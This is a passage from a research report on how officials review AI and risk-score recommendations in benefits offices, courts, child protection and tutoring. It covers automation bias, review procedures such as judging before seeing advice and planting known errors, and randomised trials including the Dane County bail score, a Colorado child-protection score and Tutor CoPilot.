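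This is some of the best evidence here that officials' discretion can be useful, because it comes from decisions about real people. But doing better than random departures is fairly easy, and it doesn't rule out that a good predictive model would have found the same households.

### What stronger models change

As AI models improve, officials gain more from their advice, but leaving the final answer to officials also loses more performance compared with using the AI alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people improved most over working alone when the AI was better than they were (an effect size of 0.74), but these were also the cases in which the pair did clearly worse than the AI.

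With an excellent chatbot, the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, but at least 20 points lower than the chatbot's. Where automation is lawful, having caseworkers choose the answer would therefore be justified only if they contributed something that the test didn't measure and that outweighed the lost accuracy.

Everything the chatbot or GPT-5 needed in these experiments was in writing, so the experiments contain many recorded facts (X) and almost no unrecorded ones (U). A stronger model will read the disability file better than a weaker one and be less likely to miss the note on page 61, but it can't use the claimant's struggle to get out of her chair if nobody wrote that down.

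As models improve, the case for augmentation remains but changes. It becomes harder to justify having officials double-check answers to questions that the file can settle. Officials are more likely to be useful for finding facts that aren't in the file and making choices that the law deliberately leaves open.

### From the test to the office

Most of these experiments probably make officials look more vigilant than they would be at work. In the aircraft test, half of the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A caseworker using good software might see one error in fifty files. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An experiment would need hundreds of cases per person to reproduce this, and few participants would tolerate that.

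The participants also had no queue of cases waiting. The federal judges had 50 minutes to answer a single question about which state's law applied. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so the test found no evidence that the chatbot saves time. It also did not measure what they would do at the end of a day with clients still waiting.

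The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. The cadets took a 12-minute survey, approximately, for a tiny amount of course credit, and no real aircraft were involved. Real danger might make them check the machine's advice more carefully, but it might also make them follow it to avoid blame, like the judge in the earlier model who jails people rather than override a recommendation.

Experiments that use invented cases probably understate how useful officials are, because officials can't gather new information about them. A caseworker can't ask an invented SNAP applicant about rent and learn about a second job, and an official can't phone an invented teacher's colleagues. Only trials on live cases can include this part of the work.

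An experiment that places advice beside every question also can't measure whether an agency's staff will want that advice. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles in which caseworkers could use a benefits chatbot in their everyday work. Their use tended to decline, and the report concluded that such tools need continuing support from the organisation.

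## Experiments on keeping a reviewer's judgement independent

In most of those experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then accepted or rejected it. Agencies can change this procedure, and researchers have tested several ways to do so. A good change raises the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct (*c*) without raising the share of right ones they spoil (*w*) by too much.

### Judging before seeing the advice

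The official can record a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion or number to pull later judgements towards it. A caseworker who has read the disability file and written "grant" can compare that decision with the software's refusal.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a 2026 simulation of welfare decisions, suggests that reviewers correct fewer errors in routine cases when they see the recommendation first. The correction rate fell by between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points. But the reviewers were four open-source language models, and the paper presents its results as directional evidence, not estimates of how people behave.

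Yan (2026) ran the best test with people, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university judged 12 classroom scenarios, such as one about a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. They had to choose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who judged before seeing the advice got 53.5% right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first.

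In an earlier study, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 practising veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who made their own judgements before seeing the AI's went on to change only 5% of the findings on which they disagreed with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

| Share of answers right | Wrong advice, seen first | Wrong advice, judging first | Right advice, seen first | Right advice, judging first |
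| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan (trainee teachers) | 37.3% | 53.5% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (radiologists, clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |

In both studies, judging first improved accuracy when the advice was wrong and reduced it slightly when the advice was right. The trainees gained 16.2 points with wrong advice and lost 1 with right advice, so judging first would improve their overall accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 6% of the time. The radiologists gained 4 points and lost 2, so their threshold is about 33%. Both thresholds are rough. Yan's results can't rule out a loss of about 12 points with right advice, which would raise the trainees' threshold above 40%. Still, judging first looks more useful with mediocre software than with software that errs on 2% of claims, unless officials know something that isn't in the file.

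The protection from judging first may also disappear once people see the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had laypeople read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, while a fictitious AI sometimes indicated the opposite. In their first experiment, 66% of those who judged first were right before they saw a wrong AI assessment. After seeing it, only 43% were right, not significantly better than the 34% in the group that saw the AI assessment first. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. Over 40% of each group chose a "medium" probability of guilt, an option that a caseworker deciding a claim doesn't have.

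Judging first need not take longer. The radiologists spent an average of 189 seconds on each image when they judged first and 191 when they didn't, though times varied so much that a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. Users may still dislike judging first. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scoring sleep recordings counted events most accurately when the AI checked their work at the end, but many wanted its help from the start. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that advice that comes after doctors make their own diagnosis can feel like a threat, especially to senior experts. That might explain why the radiologists changed their judgements so little.

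### Letting someone else settle disagreements

If officials rarely change their minds, the agency can ask somebody else. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with over 41,000 past decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists and predictions of rearrest. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. But tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had already formed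 a view. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the invented benefits office, having a second person read one claim in three would cut the time available for each reading from 6 minutes to 4.5. The office could reduce staff costs by having junior staff judge first and using senior staff only for disagreements.

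If reviewers are alerted only when they disagree with the AI, they get no warning about mistakes they both make. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had laypeople decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version, participants saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants had made the same mistake, so no alert appeared. Overall they got 93.2% right, not significantly better than when they saw the advice immediately. Letting people request advice didn't improve overall accuracy either.

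The design that Chohlas-Wood simulated for food benefits combines these ideas, since a caseworker makes a preliminary decision before the language model checks for discrepancies. The simulation assumed a correction rate of 80%, which the tie-breakers' 71% makes more plausible if the reviewer is someone other than the caseworker, who may defend the original decision. The software should probably also assess the case before it receives the caseworker's opinion, which could sway its output. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this danger in medicine.

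### Explanations, evidence and options

Another approach is to show reviewers why the software reached its answer, or how confident it is. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. Kokje and colleagues also tried adding a score for how similar two faces were, but it didn't improve accuracy.

The reason may be that a plausible explanation is often as hard to check as the case itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A caseworker would have to read the file to check an explanation that the claimant "shows good functional recovery", but a link to the surgeon's letter would make checking easier than assessing the case unaided.

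An assistant that links to evidence has reduced reviewers' errors in one court task. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, but somebody should first check that the creditor's papers support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites passages from the papers for each legal requirement. People using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address than people without it. They were also 24% to 34% faster on most requirements. The assistant's fixed list of requirements should help with omissions too, because a requirement with no supporting passage is a visible gap. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the citations from that of the rest of the assistant.

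Software could also give evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls "evaluative AI". In the disability claim, it would put the surgeon's letter and the physiotherapist's note side by side. But the choice of options and evidence can steer people too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared recommending a treatment with listing treatments to consider or avoid. People given treatments to consider moved towards them about equally whether the treatments were good or poor. The list of treatments to avoid had little effect overall, but when it wrongly included good treatments, the share of people choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

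Withholding weak recommendations carries a different risk. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a wrong prediction. Withholding wrong predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. The test also favoured the method because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, whereas office software can withhold only those it rates as uncertain.

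### Pauses and written reasons

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts or delays that keep people from quickly accepting an AI's answer. The software might make the reviewer wait for its answer, or ask the reviewer why the answer could be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment about choosing food, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. They helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking, but caseworkers who don't may need the help more.

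Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective measures often frustrate users, and that too much disruption can make their work worse.

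Requiring a written reason also takes time, and its effect depends on when the agency asks for one. If officials must justify only their overrides, agreeing with the software becomes the quicker way to finish a file. It would be better to require reasons for both agreements and overrides, or for a random sample of both, and to have officials write them before seeing the recommendation, because a tired caseworker or a language model can easily produce a reason afterwards.

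### Feedback, training and accountability

Reviewers can't learn when to trust software if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's review and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.30, though the true effect could be zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse together than the better of the two alone (−0.31). No study varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

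A benefits caseworker may never hear what happened to a refused claimant. The agency could send caseworkers the results of audits and appeals, but these arrive months later, and appeals cover only the claimants who complained. Feedback can also make people less careful. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied on an AI more after repeatedly seeing it get faces right. Telling caseworkers which kinds of claim the software gets wrong would be more useful than reminding them that it is right 98% of the time.

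In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) wants training to cover how people make decisions with AI as well as how to operate it. Older evidence suggests that this helps with only one kind of error. In a 2000 follow-up to the flying simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that participants taught about automation bias became less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events it had failed to flag. Having two people monitor the same aid didn't help either, perhaps because both were watching the same screen instead of judging independently.

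In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Fear of blame can also push officials towards following the software, so an agency could audit the process instead of the results. Auditors would check whether the caseworker opened the medical records and phoned the claimant when the evidence conflicted. Audits should cover decisions that agree with the software as well as overrides. Process audits seem sensible, but they need a trial with real staff, who might learn to open records without reading them.

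### Planting known errors

Airport security offers a way to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Software inserts false images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. After the screener reports or misses the threat, a message reveals that it was artificial, and supervisors receive each screener's detection rate. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise get no practice at finding them, and managers would not know how often screeners would miss one.

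A benefits office could do something similar with closed files. It would change the names, leave the physiotherapist's note out of the summary, and put the file in a caseworker's queue. Live claims are unsuitable because, unlike a false bomb, a planted refusal could harm a claimant if the agency failed to intercept it.

Kokje and colleagues' results show why planted errors should resemble real ones. They checked participants' attention by showing them a man and a woman whom the AI had labelled as the same person. Only two of 248 participants failed more than one of these checks. Yet in the experiment that compared immediate advice with alerts, participants given immediate advice followed the AI on 28% of its real errors. An office that planted only absurd mistakes would greatly overestimate how often its reviewers catch real errors. Its tests should also include files that the software got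 right, because caseworkers who expect traps may start rejecting good advice.

Suppose each caseworker reviews 20 files with planted errors, which takes two hours at six minutes a file. If a caseworker catches ten of the errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If the whole office reviews 400 such files and catches half the errors, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%, for 40 hours of work. The method is therefore much better for testing a review procedure than for ranking employees. Staff should know that the tests exist, even if they don't know which files contain planted errors.

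Courts have less room to test reviewers with planted errors. A judge should never rule on a record that the court has secretly falsified, and grading judges against an answer key would threaten their independence, especially where the law leaves the answer open. But a court could plant errors in practice files for the clerks who check default-judgment papers, because checking the balance in a claim against the account statement has a clear right answer.

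### Which remedies survive a heavy workload

Showing reviewers the AI's advice first, as is usual, works less well under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 laypeople solve logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than the other groups but relied more on wrong advice. These differences didn't appear without time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts also gave AI advice more weight when short of time.

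An office that gives caseworkers four minutes for each file is unlikely to keep using pauses and written reasons, because they take time that caseworkers need for reading. Training doesn't give them more time. The agency can keep asking caseworkers to judge before they see the recommendation if it does so only for doubtful claims, but a caseworker with four hundred files may just enter a guess to make the recommendation appear. Tie-breaking works only if the agency can pay for the second reader.

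Links to evidence are the most promising remedy for a busy office, because they made checking both faster and more accurate. Planting errors is also practical, since a small sample is enough to estimate how often the whole office misses them. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors at their normal pace, the agency should give reviewers fewer files or stop describing their review as a safeguard.

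## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and tutoring

Planting errors in a machine's output can show how often reviewers miss its mistakes, but not whether defendants, children or claimants end up better off. To measure that, an agency can give its officials an AI tool in a random half of real cases and compare outcomes for the people in each half. Without random assignment, it is harder to separate the tool's effect from other differences between cases. Some trials measure only the time saved, but three randomised trials, in bail hearings, child protection and maths tutoring, measured what happened to the people concerned.

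### A bail recommendation in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner acts as the judge at the first hearing after an arrest. The commissioner can release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before going free. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received a computed recommendation in a random half of these hearings. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used the person's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss court or commit a new crime if released, and a second formula turned the scores into the recommendation.

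PBS Wisconsin described a May 2018 hearing for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner thought the decision was a "close call". The PSA recommended a signature bond, and the commissioner agreed. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but he missed his sentencing in October. A single case can't show whether the recommendation helped, because the commissioner might have released him anyway.

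Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They could work out what the PSA recommended even in hearings where the judge never saw it. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives these figures:

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
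| --- | --- | --- |
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it. But the judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so the recommendation seems to have affected which defendants got cash bail more than how many did. If the judge had always followed it, about 36% would have got cash bail.

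### Outcomes that nobody can see

It is hard to tell whether these changes made the judge's decisions more accurate. Researchers can count mistaken releases, in which police rearrest someone released on a signature bond. But they can't count cases of needless bail, because nobody sees how the people given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

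Random assignment offers a way round this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750 people on signature bonds. Police arrest 170 of them again, and 580 stay out of trouble. With the recommendation, the judge also releases 750, but police arrest 160 again and 590 stay out of trouble. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released everyone, but because chance alone decided who went into which half, that number, *N*, should be about the same in both. The judge set needless bail for *N* − 580 people without the recommendation and *N* − 590 with it. Whatever *N* is, the recommendation prevented 10 cases of needless bail as well as 10 mistaken releases.

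In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge followed the recommendation more often, but there was no significant change in either kind of error.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so its performance is harder to estimate. The researchers could see what happened when the judge released someone for whom the PSA had recommended bail, but not what would have happened when the judge set bail and the PSA had recommended release. For those cases, they calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even at best, it would have set needless bail significantly more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

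Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone did worse than the judge. For new arrests, however, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Many people would consider the new arrest worse, and in that case it is unclear from the data which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

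The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that decisions changed but outcomes did not. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when judges saw the PSA. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed new offences, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

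Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, or bail itself may have made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. If bail has little effect, the accuracy figures also mean less, because setting bail for somebody who would otherwise commit a crime counts as a correct decision even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway.

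The trial's other weakness is that it covers very few judges. An earlier analysis evaluated only one, so another judge might have used the PSA better or worse. The county announced in a memo (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*) that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from January 2020, although the researchers still had two years of outcomes to collect.

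### A risk score for child-protection teams

A second trial had better results. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect. They read out each report, look up the family's history and decide whether to send an investigator, which they do about 30% of the time. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a risk score improved these decisions. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have the score available or not.

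The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Most of the score's predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection, and it did not use the new allegation. Teams looked at the score, which came with no recommendation, only after hearing the whole report. They could ignore it, but recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

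Hospital records helped with the problem of unseen outcomes because they show later injuries whether or not a team investigated. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The rate of investigation did not rise. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference in injury admissions at least this large about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.068), which is above the usual 5% limit. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that just met the limit (*p* = 0.046).

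Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and other ways of combining them gave similar but sometimes weaker results. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, which is unlikely to be chance, though this was not a planned comparison. They detected no change in repeat reports or foster-care placements, but the trial was too small to detect even large effects on placements. Overall, the trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

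### How the score could help without dictating the choice

The chance of an investigation varied little with a child's risk, and giving teams the score barely changed this, so a shift towards investigating high-scoring children does not explain the result. There were sensible reasons for the weak link between risk and investigation. State law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, but did not require one for a family with a long history if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Some high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have added little.

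The teams seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than equivalent children in the group without the score. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children investigated, compared with 6% without the score. Investigators did not routinely see the score, so this difference probably reflects better choices by the teams rather than more thorough visits.

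Grimon and Mills propose that the score condensed years of scattered records into one number, so the teams could pay more attention to information the score didn't include and better consider the new allegation in light of the family's history. If a neighbour reports screaming next door and the score is 17, the team already knows that the family has a troubled record. It can concentrate on what has changed, such as whether a parent has a new partner or has lost custody.

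Notes from the meetings offer some support for this. When teams had the score, they were more likely to mention siblings or custody and to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", each by about 4 percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes showed uncertainty, but it hardly changed in other cases. The same pattern appeared for discussions of at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit.

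However, word counts are only a rough guide to what people were thinking, and seeing any score might have reminded teams to consider the family's history. The mechanism is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Another trial could do so by giving some teams a plain summary of the family's history instead of a score.

The score may also have reduced one racial disparity. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change could easily be misleading.

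### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial shows augmentation, but the evidence for synergy is less certain because Grimon and Mills could not legally base decisions on the score alone. They had to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

For children about whom the teams' decisions matched the score, the researchers used the real outcomes. For children whom the teams investigated but who would not have been investigated based on the score, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children who would have been investigated based on the score but whom the teams did not investigate, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

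Teams using the score did better than the score alone under the assumptions that Grimon and Mills consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is still encouraging for the teams because those assumptions favoured the score alone. Relying on the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, without an apparent further reduction in harm to them.

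A separate estimate suggests that requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would have added little. When teams couldn't see the score, the children rated 20 whom they didn't investigate later suffered far more harm than average. When teams could see it, they seem to have found most of the high-scoring children who needed help, and those they didn't investigate did only slightly worse than the average child.

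The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that, which seems cheap if it prevented serious harm to even a few children. The study is part of a research programme led partly by the tool's main developer, so a trial by an unconnected team would be valuable.

### Suggested replies for tutors

Tutors constantly have to judge what to say next, though they usually make no formal decisions about a pupil's rights. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that helps with this judgement. Tutors taught maths by text chat to pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) who were behind for their grade. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor could edit one, ask for more, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them all. The researchers had built the strategies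 from recordings of experienced teachers explaining their thinking aloud.

The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 and covered 783 tutors, 1,013 pupils and 4,136 sessions. The company running the tutoring randomly chose which tutors got the tool. At the end of a lesson, pupils could take a short test that they had to pass to move on. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and in 62% of sessions with tutors who did not.

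The gain came mostly from weaker tutors. Among tutors the company had rated lowest before the trial, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, and among the least experienced it rose from 61% to 68%. That brought them at least level with the better tutors who worked without the tool. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often offered generic praise such as "good job". Some complained that they had to simplify the suggestions because they were "too smart" for the pupils.

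The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, whereas training programmes can cost thousands. But the gains were on tests taken straight after the lesson. End-of-year maths scores, which Wang and colleagues had originally planned to measure, did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence against the tool, because pupils switched between tutors with and without it and most had few sessions with it. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, a very small gain. The tutoring company has since gone bankrupt, according to *Jonathan Bechtel on AI tutoring (from my email)* (Bechtel 2025), so a repeat of the trial would need a new partner.

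A later British trial reversed the roles. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM model wrote the messages to secondary-school pupils, and a human tutor checked each one before it went out. The trial involved 165 pupils and 17 tutors. The tutors approved over 76% of the messages with no changes or only tiny ones, such as deleting an emoji. Pupils who received LearnLM's messages did at least as well as those taught by a human tutor alone, and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems.

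LearnLM had good results with tutors supervising it, but the trial can't show how much the tutors added. They may have improved the other 24% of messages, or LearnLM might have done just as well unsupervised.

### Why the results differ

The three main trials differ in several ways at once:

| | Bail | Child protection | Tutoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI provided | Risk scores and a recommendation | A risk score | Suggested replies, on request |
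| What the person knew and the AI didn't | Anything not on the list of recorded facts | The new allegation | The curriculum and the pupil's earlier work |
| Who decided | One judge | A team | One tutor |
| Quality of the tool | Weak at separating risks locally | Fairly good at ranking risks | Useful, sometimes too advanced |
| Main result | No improvement | Fewer injury admissions | Higher pass rates |

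People in all three trials had information that the AI lacked, so extra information alone can't be enough. Knowing exactly what the AI leaves out may matter more. The social workers knew that the score covered only the family's history, and supervisors still remembered this correctly at the end of the trial. Participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment similarly knew which fact the software lacked. But the PSA also uses a short list of recorded facts, so judges could probably have worked out what it omitted too.

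Discussing cases as a group may have helped the social workers, because a colleague can object if someone relies too heavily on the score. Discussion can't be essential, though, since tutors improved while working alone. Larger child-protection teams also did not benefit significantly more from the score than smaller ones.

AI can help by making recommendations as well as by giving information, though recommendations may put more pressure on officials. A judge who releases somebody against a recommendation may fear the blame if it goes wrong, whereas a social worker who receives only a score has no recommendation to defy. Tutor CoPilot helped even though it suggested complete replies. Unlike the PSA's recommendations, its suggestions came only when tutors asked for them, several at a time, and tutors could ignore them without consequences. Writing a reply is also the kind of task in which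 people and AI tended to do well together in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

The quality of the tools explains part of the difference. A standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The child-protection score achieved 0.76. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in various places. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the tools predict different things. In Dane County, however, the PSA's scores only weakly predicted who would miss court.

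The most convincing explanation is that some of the decisions could achieve more than others. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of defendants, basing bail decisions on even a perfect score could hardly reduce crime or missed court dates. An investigation, by contrast, can lead to help for a child in danger, and a better reply can help a pupil straight away. An agency should therefore check whether better decisions would change much before it buys a tool to improve them.

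The Dane County result is probably typical of courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The Colorado and tutoring results are more promising, but each comes from one place and needs repeating.

Three trials are too few to show how much each difference contributed. An agency could find out by changing one thing at a time. For example, a benefits office could show caseworkers a summary of a claimant's earlier applications after they had read the new medical evidence, and add a recommendation to grant or refuse for only some of them. Senior staff who did not know which caseworkers had seen a recommendation could then investigate a random sample of claims from both groups, including refusals.

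## How officials treat scores in everyday use

Most agencies adopt a score without running a trial first. But their ordinary records include the software's recommendation, the official's decision, and sometimes what happened to the person afterwards. Researchers have used these records to study how often officials depart from a score and whether doing so helps.

### Judges who take some of the advice

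The bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues is the usual evidence for how much a score could achieve. They trained a model on past cases and simulated the results if it had made the release decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. Cases were assigned to judges by chance, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

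The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of minor offences and treated low-risk people accused of serious offences as dangerous.

Those gains come from a simulation in which the software replaces the judge. When a judge only receives advice, the gain depends on which advice the judge follows. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. The 2019 version of the study also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

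One reason was a disagreement about what sentencing is for. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. They also tended to depart from the advice in favour of defendants who were married or had jobs. Leniency towards the young is an error if the only aim is to predict reoffending, but if blame matters too, judges may be applying the law as intended. In the same records, judges' departures also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend.

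Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that strictly following the software would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Judges' discretion therefore seems to have limited the change the legislature wanted.

Kentucky shows how overrides can widen a racial gap even if the score treats everyone alike. A 2011 law there made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. The economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in jailing then grew for two reasons, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from the default. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already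 concluded from Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that about 10% of the 62 judges they studied beat the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 90% did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The successful group is only about six judges, so it would be worth checking whether the same ones stay ahead in later years.

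Ashesh Rambachan's analysis of Kleinberg's data suggests letting a model decide only the cases in which judges make systematic mistakes about risk. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes. Letting the model decide those cases gave better results than leaving every case to the judges, but whether it was better to let the model decide every case depended on how one weighed jailing against crime. His 20% is compatible with Angelova's 90% because it is a minimum that counts only mistakes no reasonable preference or extra information could explain.

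Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that scores have modest effects overall. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, although more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also report that judges often override scores and show no sign of using them as a shortcut. This seems right for American courts, and it should reassure people who expected judges to follow scores automatically. But judges who often override scores may still follow them in the wrong cases. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected plenty of good advice and accepted plenty of bad advice in the same test.

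### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Researchers can test whether officials catch a score's errors only if they know which scores were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they learned this by accident because of a software fault.

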